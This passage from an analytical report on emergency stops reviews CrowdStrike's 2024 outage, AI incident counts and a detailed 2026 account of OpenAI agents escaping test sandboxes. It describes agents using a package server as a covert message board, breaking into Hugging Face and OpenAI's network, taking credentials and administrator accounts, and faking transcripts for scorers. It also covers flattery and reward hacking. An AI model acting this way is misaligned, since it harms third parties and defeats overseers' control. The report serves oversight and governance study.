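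On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon program on Windows computers. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system to catch attacks early, and an error at that level can crash the whole machine. The update made Falcon read data that did not exist. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed.

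Withdrawing the update did little for those machines, because many crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a repair mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand and one by one, and encrypted disks also required a recovery key. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of installations of the affected type were back online. The company had detected the fault and withdrawn the update within an hour and a half, but hospitals, airlines and banks felt the effects for days.

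CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, but it sent this kind of update, which describes newly observed attacks, to everyone at once. Delaying these updates leaves customers exposed for longer. But if the company had first sent the update to 1% of the machines that crashed, and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for these updates afterwards.

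Staged release can miss some faults. A crashed computer may be unable to report that it has crashed, so the process has to treat a missing report as a sign of failure. Some faults develop over weeks, or affect only a rare kind of customer who is not among the first 1% to receive the update. Rollback also restores only the program. It does not reverse payments the new version has already sent, or undo its conversion of a database to a format the old version can't read. Similarly, changing the version of an AI agent's model does not undo the actions the agent has already taken.

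### Containment decided in advance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on responding to computer attacks. The 2012 edition said that decisions such as whether to shut down or disconnect a system are much easier if an organisation has already settled its containment strategy. It recommended a separate strategy for each major kind of incident and listed factors to weigh, including possible damage, the need to preserve evidence and the loss of service.

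The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), makes this preparation part of everyday risk management. It advises organisations to state in their policies who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. It also allows security software to contain an incident automatically, responders to choose the action themselves, or an outside firm to act for the organisation.

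The guidance is voluntary for most organisations and does not set triggers for them, so a company could follow it and still write a poor rule. But the company would at least have to name someone who could shut the system down, which Knight had not done for its router.

### Conditions for a stop that needs no decision

An automatic stop needs a trigger that a machine can measure, a safe state that people have identified in advance, enough independence from the thing it stops, and a rule for when its instruction conflicts with a person's. Different failures involve different requirements.

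| Case | Trigger | Safe state | Independence | Precedence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Worked | Known: one aircraft up, one down | Worked | Contradictory rules |
| Knight Capital | A limit existed but stopped nothing | Wrongly taken to be the old code | The monitor slowed down as trading grew | No rule on disconnecting |
| China, 2016 | Worked | Market closed, which sellers feared | Traders could move the index towards the trigger | Clear |
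| CrowdStrike | Crashes, noticed after general release | Known: a computer without the faulty file | The repair needed a computer that could start | Not in dispute |

Some of these conditions carry over easily to AI systems. A company can measure how much money an agent has spent, how many messages it has sent and whether it has contacted a forbidden address, and can set a limit on each. It has no comparable way to measure whether an agent has misunderstood its task. The safe state is also less obvious when an agent is halfway through moving a customer's records from one database to another, because stopping there may leave two incomplete copies.

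Independence means at least that the agent cannot change the limit, the records it relies on or the credentials that a stop would revoke. Precedence matters even when the stop is fully automatic. OpenAI's planned mechanism would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, so someone has to decide beforehand whether an engineer who answers a minute late may overrule the stop and let the run continue.

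## Who noticed and who stopped the system in recorded AI incidents

Automatic stops have so far played a small part in halting AI systems. Perez found 241 incidents in which something stopped the system, but a mechanism built into the system did so in only 32. In the rest, companies withdrew products, regulators and courts issued orders, or a platform or cloud provider cut the system off. In another 972 incidents, nothing stopped the system.

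### How Perez counted the stops

The AI Incident Database includes near misses as well as actual harm. Perez took a copy from May 2026, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers.

The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system and whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled disagreements between the models using rules he had set in advance, except that he personally decided disputed cases involving physical harm or an autonomous system.

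| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A mechanism built into the system | 32 |

Some of the best-known stops came after people died. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The regulator acted on preliminary evidence, but the grounding could protect only later passengers.

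It is not always clear what should count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez records no stop because his rules exclude withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. Yet he counts Uber's suspension, which also followed a completed harm. Such contested cases affect the total, but probably not the overall pattern. When Perez resolved the doubtful cases the other way, the share of incidents without a stop rose from 80% to about 86%.

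His three questions don't cover when someone first noticed the problem or how long a decision took. The counts can therefore be evidence that authority was missing, but they don't show whether anyone would have noticed the problem early enough to use that authority.

### Missing authority and unused stops

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system by pressing a switch or using a legal power, but nobody did. In the other 632, stopping the system required something that did not exist. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

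At first, this seems to strongly support the view that detection achieves little without authority. Perez's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing decisions. Journalists documented a racial skew in 2016, and defendants challenged the scores in court, but no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw the program.

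In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, with some cautionary limits. This example is less clear than it looks, because a court that hears a challenge and lets a practice continue arguably has the authority to stop it and has decided not to. Perez acknowledges that in borderline cases it is hard to tell whether nobody used an available stop or no stop existed.

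The pattern also depends on the kind of harm. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the economic cases, 90% of the societal ones and 83% of the informational ones, but in only 20% of the physical ones. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision, which includes self-driving cars but not automatic emergency braking. For agentic systems, the pattern reverses, with technology missing in 30 of the 35 incidents where a stop was possible but absent.

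His figures by degree of autonomy also allow a fuller breakdown. The row for unused stops is the totals minus the other rows.

| | Non-agentic systems | Systems that assist a human decision | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Something stopped the system | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
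| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents without a stop (57%), someone could have stopped the system and didn't, compared with 26% for non-agentic systems. Perez's finding that agentic systems mostly lack the technical means of stopping therefore applies only to the minority of cases in which no stop was available. In the rest, people may not have noticed in time, or may have noticed and held back like the staff at Richmond. The counts don't separate these possibilities.

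A technical gap can also be a failure of detection. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky, killing the driver. Perez classifies this as a technical gap. The car had brakes but no way to recognise the trailer in time. An unknown number of the 126 technical gaps may be similar cases, in which better detection could have prevented the harm without any new authority.

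The agentic group also contains few of the systems that people now call AI agents. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The number of vehicles may also help explain why agentic systems were stopped more often than others. In 2021, for example, California regulators used their existing power to suspend Pony.ai's permit, which halted its driverless tests. Perez, however, thinks the evidence does not show why stops became more common with autonomy.

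### How reliable the counts are

The database depends on public reports, and newspapers are more likely to report a disaster than a system that someone switched off in time. As a hypothetical example, suppose people stop half of 5,000 incidents, and the public hears about 40% of the unstopped incidents but only 10% of the stopped ones. The database would then contain 1,000 incidents without a stop and 250 with one, so 80% of its entries would show no stop, although the true figure was 50%. Perez's 80% is therefore compatible with quite a good record of stopping AI systems. The database also includes near misses, which reduces this bias by an unknown amount.

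The finding about authority depends heavily on how Perez classifies deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms. His rules count these cases as gaps in authority because victims mainly lacked a legal duty they could enforce and a remedy that worked across borders. But he acknowledges in the same rules that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so one could reasonably call many of these gaps technical.

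If about 190 of the 506 cases changed category, authority would account for only half of the 632. The 506 include 236 cases of informational harm, one of the categories where such content mainly falls, so this convention alone could in principle decide whether authority or technology accounts for more cases.

The two models' answers also often differed. They matched in about 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. After allowing for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez points out that this measure understates agreement when most cases fall into one category. That explains less of the low score here, because the largest feasibility category contains only about half the incidents. He has no measure of agreement for the split between authority and technology.

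Agreement between the models did not guarantee a correct answer either. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five, which shows that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake. He chose hard and important cases, so this proportion is not an error rate for the whole set. The main pattern still held when he kept only the incidents on which the models had agreed independently.

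Perez counts only two systems that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The Cruise case may not be resistance, since a car that drives off is not necessarily trying to escape. But half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, and Perez's copy of the database ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

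### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's August technical report gives dates, and often exact times, for what the company's agents did and how staff responded. On 12 May 2026 an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed. It left a note on a shared software-package server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

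By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet without permission. That day, agents in another piece of research found the exposed credentials of six Hugging Face accounts and used them to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

At around the same time, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with this information. In early July, nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or understand its significance. The warning apparently never reached them, though they were best placed to act on it. The team may have reported it and got no answer, or may have had no obvious person to tell.

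The delay did harm that a later shutdown could not undo. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained while agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made them more likely to see the package server as a message board during the July tests.

Agents gained administrator rights over the server on the evening of 26 June. After the alert on 27 June, the on-call staff advised letting the run continue. OpenAI does not say whom they advised, or who would have made the final decision if they had recommended a stop.

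The agents went on using the server for another week, until they overloaded it late on 4 July and it went down. Unlike the alert, the outage led responders to act. On 5 July they found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a break-in, and took the server offline.

OpenAI's responders were able to act within hours once they believed something was wrong. Their evidence had improved since 27 June, and a broken server is harder to ignore than an unusual pattern of traffic. Recognizing the problem seems to have been a greater obstacle than getting the authority to act. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because ending an evaluation may require different permission from taking down a server that has already failed.

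Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The staff who saw forbidden internet access in May and investigated the alert in June did notice those signs, but what they saw did not lead anyone to stop the system.

After the stop on 5 July, OpenAI had a rebuilt server running early the next morning and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Responders had repaired the weakness they found, reported it to JFrog, which makes the server software, and tightened access, but the agents found another weakness.

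The agents had a strong reason to keep looking for ways around the restrictions. No model has solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers them a significant reason why the agents began looking. If staff had been required to find out why the agents broke in, as well as how, before restarting the evaluation, they might have removed those tasks or waited longer to restart.

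### Two companies with half the evidence each

The next attack was much larger. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were all supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage one another's work.

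OpenAI's list of key events shows no alert between 8 July, when the agents got out, and 19 July. Hugging Face noticed first. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained internal data from one of its production servers, and at 16:07 they ran their first command there. The last action recorded in Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after that first command.

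Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. The company does not say when it first knew about the intruder. Its staff had authority over their own servers, so the slowest step was probably connecting the signals. In noze's account, the last action came after the security team had cut network access.

Hugging Face's staff may have shut out only what remained of an attack that was already shrinking. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why. According to noze, the number of recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July.

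They had full authority, but they also had trouble investigating the attack because they lacked a suitable tool at first. They gave the attackers' commands to leading commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

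Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own AI system, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found out on 20 July, when responders tried to help Hugging Face by asking it to revoke credentials they had found among files the agents had stored with another company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at a security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server.

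The record does not show when Hugging Face found that name. If it was before 16 July, asking OpenAI directly could have identified the agents' owner several days earlier. For about a week after the attack, Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in but could not switch off the agents, while OpenAI, which could, did not know they were responsible.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts inside the company's research network, where agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The alert had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

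By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before anyone began to stop them, they solved the hacking task they had been given.

OpenAI's new rules would probably have shortened this delay. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real incident or pause. If the same limits had applied to this alert, the pause would have come by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the secrets. However, the rules cover alerts from the system that monitors models' written reasoning, and this alert came from an ordinary security tool.

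The published times do not show whether obtaining permission was the slow part, because OpenAI does not separate the five and a half hours into time spent diagnosing the problem, getting permission and carrying out the order.

The shutdown then took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used as message boards. They also blocked new runs of the evaluation that day. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, but the extra version kept running until staff found it on 29 July. The last known copy therefore stopped ten days after the first order. By that stage, OpenAI's executives were receiving regular reports, so a lack of authority was unlikely to be the main obstacle. The company's plan to build a tool for finding and halting evaluations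 everywhere suggests that it lacked adequate technical means.

### Where the time went

The table lists these events alongside the US government's order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's models. Times to a stop are measured from the first signal unless otherwise noted.

| Event | First signal, and who saw it | Who could act | Time to a stop | Time to tell those affected | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
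| OpenAI agents reach the internet, by 26 May | Forbidden access, seen by an internal team | OpenAI, but the record does not show which staff | About 40 days, until the server went offline | No record | Probably escalation |
| Agents take over the package server, 26 June | Monitoring alert to on-call staff, 27 June | OpenAI's responders, at least over the server | 8 days | 9 days to tell the server's maker | Assessment |
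| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring, at an unknown hour | Hugging Face over its servers, OpenAI over the agents | About 46 hours from the first command | Public notice 3 days after the last action | Connecting the signals |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own network, 19 July | Monitoring alert to OpenAI | OpenAI | 5 hours 34 minutes to the first action, 10 days to the last known copy | OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role the next day, 9 days after the break-in began | Unclear before the order, technical means afterwards |
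| Government order on Anthropic's models, 12 June | A demonstrated way around the safeguards, known to the government | The government by order, Anthropic by withdrawing the models | A reported 90 minutes to comply | Anthropic's public statement the same day | No clear delay in stopping |

It is not clear that missing authority caused the longest delay in any of these events. In May the warning apparently was not passed on far enough, and in June the responders who received it thought a stop was unnecessary. This suggests that giving someone the power to stop a system is not enough. Even OpenAI's new rule on unresolved alerts might not have changed the outcome in June. The responders knew the activity came from an authorised test, so they might have called the alert a false alarm and let the run continue.

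OpenAI may also have had a problem with authority. Its plan to settle who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart suggests that this was not clear enough before. Staff who were unsure who had the right to decide might have been more willing to conclude that no decision was needed.

The June order to Anthropic shows that a government can obtain a stop quickly even without a settled procedure. The order came three days after the public release, and according to a news report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. But the government published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the safeguard bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Full access took 19 days to return. There is too little public evidence to tell whether the stop prevented serious misuse or interrupted a useful service for little benefit.

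### What outsiders can check

Investigators need reliable records to work out why a system was stopped late. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts to convince an automatic scorer that they had solved their tasks honestly. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and that it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. If agents learned to alter those logs, a monitor could miss an incident, and investigators might later reconstruct it wrongly.

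The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which major developers' agents faked results, escaped from a test environment or did something their users had not wanted. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

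METR's work at OpenAI concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network, or OpenAI's investigation of the incident. METR's staff did not see the company's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public account of who received each warning inside OpenAI, and how they decided to respond, therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

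## What an AI developer can stop, and who inside it may decide

In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to find and stop the last copy of a model running on its own machines. A developer has even less control when other companies build agents on its model, because those agents also depend on programs, servers and accounts that the developer does not run.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, which is a model together with the ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions using tools such as e-mail or a bank account.

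| Place | What a halt achieves | What it leaves behind | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The agent gets no new instructions | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out | The model's developer |
| Access to tools | The agent loses one route to the outside world | The program, which may retry or find another route | The company using the agent |
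| The program's server | The program stops on that machine | The model, and the chance to start the program elsewhere | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with its earlier requests to tools | The model's developer |
| The processors | Nobody can run the model on them | Chips already sold, since export controls govern purchase and not use | Chip makers or regulators |
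| The power supply | The equipment on that site stops | Everything the agent has done elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | The data centre or the electricity company |

Suppose a retailer's agent starts paying the wrong suppliers. It has sent 50 payments to the bank, and another 200 are queued in its program. If the developer cuts off the model's output, the agent can't plan anything new, but the program may still send the 200 payments. If the retailer cuts off access to the bank, the queued payments fail, but the agent may try another payment service or e-mail suppliers to promise them money.

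The retailer should probably cut off the bank first and then the model, and copy the logs before anyone switches off a server. Neither company can recover the first 50 payments without the bank's help.

Perez adds that the July attack revealed another place to intervene, the channel agents use to communicate with each other, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

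Methods for stopping a system at the processors are the least developed of those for these places. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation, but no current law requires them. A data centre can already cut the power, though this also stops other work on the same equipment.

A capable system may act against an attempt to stop it, so the means of stopping it must not depend on its cooperation.

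### A 35-second stop for research

Developers have the most control over their own research, where one company usually runs the model, the agent's program and the servers. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job receives an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has ended the job.

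OpenAI put the check there because its researchers write many different programs and change them often. A stop built into each program would be easy to leave out or break. The company says a job can no longer get output within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking again for every request.

Control Room stops the model's output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program itself may keep running. If the program has already sent a command to another computer, Control Room does not cancel that command.

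If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the software refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon apply to other research. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system. This matters because the first shutdown had not stopped the copy found on 29 July.

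Refusing every request during a fault is acceptable in research, where the main harm is lost working time. The same design would be much riskier for a public service, because a fault in the stopping mechanism could cut off every customer at once. OpenAI uses separate systems to take down its public models.

Control Room also partly settles who may order a stop. According to CIOL, either a researcher or a monitoring system can end a job. The monitor is an AI model that watches the one in training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This comes close to complete advance authorisation, because OpenAI has chosen the trigger, the intervention and the mechanism that carries it out.

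The 35 seconds are a small part of the time from incident to stop. In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If detection takes 15 minutes and the stop is then automatic, the 35 seconds are less than 4% of the total. OpenAI wants to eliminate them, but faster detection could save far more time.

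OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or said how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the triggers are well chosen.

### Rolling back a model

OpenAI's best-known rollback took place in spring 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to the company's 2 May account, staff watched the release over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April were convinced that something was wrong.

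Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Detection therefore took about two days, a mild first intervention followed within hours, and the full rollback took another day. Once the update was public, OpenAI's staff seem to have had the authority to act.

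Before OpenAI released a model update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the company's measurements looked good and users in a trial liked it. The testers could report a concern but apparently could not hold up the release. OpenAI later promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

The rollback returned users to the earlier model but could not change decisions they had already made on the flattering model's advice. An agent can leave much more to undo, because any changes it made to a customer database, for example, remain after the earlier model is restored.

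To repair the damage, staff need a reliable list of what the agent did. They can then ask the bank to return a payment, send a correction after a false message, or restore a database from a backup. Some of these repairs require other people's consent, and staff cannot make someone forget a message they have read.

A rollback during training can be more thorough, because restoring an earlier copy of the model's weights removes whatever the model has learned since. Perez reports that Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after discovering reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In April it froze some of the environments it used for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. Anthropic did not disclose either event until 31 August.

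None of these methods works on copies of a model whose weights the developer has published. The weights are a file, and anyone who downloads it can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the file from its website and change the licence for future users, but it cannot remotely disable existing copies. Whoever runs a copy controls its output and the servers it runs on, as does anyone who steals unpublished weights and runs them.

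For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan. They also advise developers to take care when business partners hold the weights, because a partner's copy may keep running after the developer has stopped its own.

### An early plan for correcting released models

In their 2023 paper, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers prepare "deployment corrections", their term for restricting or shutting down a model after its release. They argue that tests before release are not enough, because testers will miss some dangers and users may make the model more capable by connecting it to new tools.

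Their scenario about agents destabilising a small country shows how this could happen without any change to the model. The developer raises the number of prompts users may send each hour. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now keep working, and many businesses adopt them. When journalists reveal the misuse, the developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, after identifying the people responsible and adding other protections.

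O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to tell customers in advance, and state in the contract, that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. Without such a clause, a developer might hesitate to cut off a customer for fear of a claim for damages. The clause therefore lowers C, the cost of stopping, in the threshold formula.

The paper warns that a company that withdraws a model may lose customers to less cautious competitors and damage its reputation. It recommends that developers and regulators agree on a common approach, so that a cautious company is at less of a disadvantage. It also recommends that each developer have a dedicated response team with specific thresholds for action.

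### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Many developers have since published safety policies, but they focus on decisions made before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. One common element is a set of conditions for halting deployment plans if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are ready. This keeps a new model off the market, but a company also needs a way to stop a model that customers already use.

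Perez claims that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. He bases this mainly on the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The requirements depend on a model's level of capability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Perez writes that OpenAI commits at the Critical level to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards.

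*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. But the commentary calls the planned safeguards inadequate and says the framework does not specify how sure the company must be that they work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework again.

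Anthropic's original promise was stronger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next risk level. It also promised to appoint an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee the policy.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the version effective from 8 July now has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Perez finds that the company promises to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of the three competitive situations it describes, and that the policy does not deal with a model already running.

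Anthropic published five versions of this policy between 24 February and 8 July. A company that can rewrite its own rule in a few weeks is less bound by it than a pilot or stockbroker is by a regulator's rule. Still, frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes quickly, and a revision can make a rule stricter.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines capability levels at which a model may need extra protection. Perez reports that the company's only response to an unacceptable remaining risk is to withhold the model, and that it makes this judgement before release. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the text, the new governance section is thin and the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

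Perez's reading of these three policies is convincing, but his general claim goes too far if it means that developers have no written plans for a running model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit new laws, has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, investigation, mitigation and reporting. Perez does not include it in his comparison. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice also commit to withdrawing a model where necessary.

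Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, an older and more general policy, comes closer. According to Perez, it requires teams to describe a rollback plan and any support for turning features off, including how long each takes to reach all users. This would give responders the execution time they need for a time budget. Perez objects that the standard requires teams only to describe a stop, not to build one.

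OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, although its Preparedness Framework did not track flattery as a danger. Large developers can replace or take down a public model, but outsiders can't tell clearly from their main safety policies who would order this in an emergency, or on what evidence.

### Capability is a poor trigger for an emergency

A model's capability level changes when a company trains it or gives it better tools, while an incident depends on what the model is doing at a particular moment. OpenAI's agents did not need to reach a new capability level on 11 July for the attack on Hugging Face to become urgent.

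This difference helps explain why Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for responding to a loss-of-control incident, although developers had thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts, however, is triggered by conduct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

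An advisory group, executives and a board can discuss decisions about capability, because the evidence usually arrives over days or weeks. That procedure would be too slow for an attack like the one on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. A developer therefore needs separate rules for attacks that give the people on duty much more authority.

Published ratings also suggest that the policies are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. According to the study, vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check whether it has kept its word.

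These totals cover many aspects of risk management, so a low score does not prove that a company would escalate an alarm badly. They also predate the 2026 revisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The study notes that industries with decades of practice set a high standard for such a young field, but describes higher scores as already feasible.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later restored code execution in a safer, more limited form and assessed each job before letting it resume.

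No published rule required this response. OpenAI chose the scope after seeing the damage, and wrote its 30-minute rule afterwards. But the decision made sense, since any job with the same access might have had the same weakness.

In early August, tests of Astra, a model then in development, gave OpenAI another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities in hacking. OpenAI continued developing the model but, Perez reports, paused internal work with it that did not meet stronger security controls and moved it to isolated environments.

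This decision only partly followed a rule. The Preparedness Framework supplied the threshold, but Perez reads it as also requiring a halt to all further development, and OpenAI did not go that far. The company could reply that the halt applies only to a model known to have reached the threshold, and that it acted earlier than it had to. It could also argue that the stronger controls were the safeguards the framework calls for.

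The disagreement depends on what to do when tests are inconclusive. A company can avoid a halt by leaving the question open if doubt does not count as reaching the threshold, but it may have to stop work on many harmless models if every doubt counts. A rule written beforehand should specify how probable a Critical capability must be before development stops. The public accounts of OpenAI's framework include no such figure.

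In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI named both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Its largest planned run stayed on hold and restarted on 28 August, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*. OpenAI seems to have decided the length of the pause as it went along.

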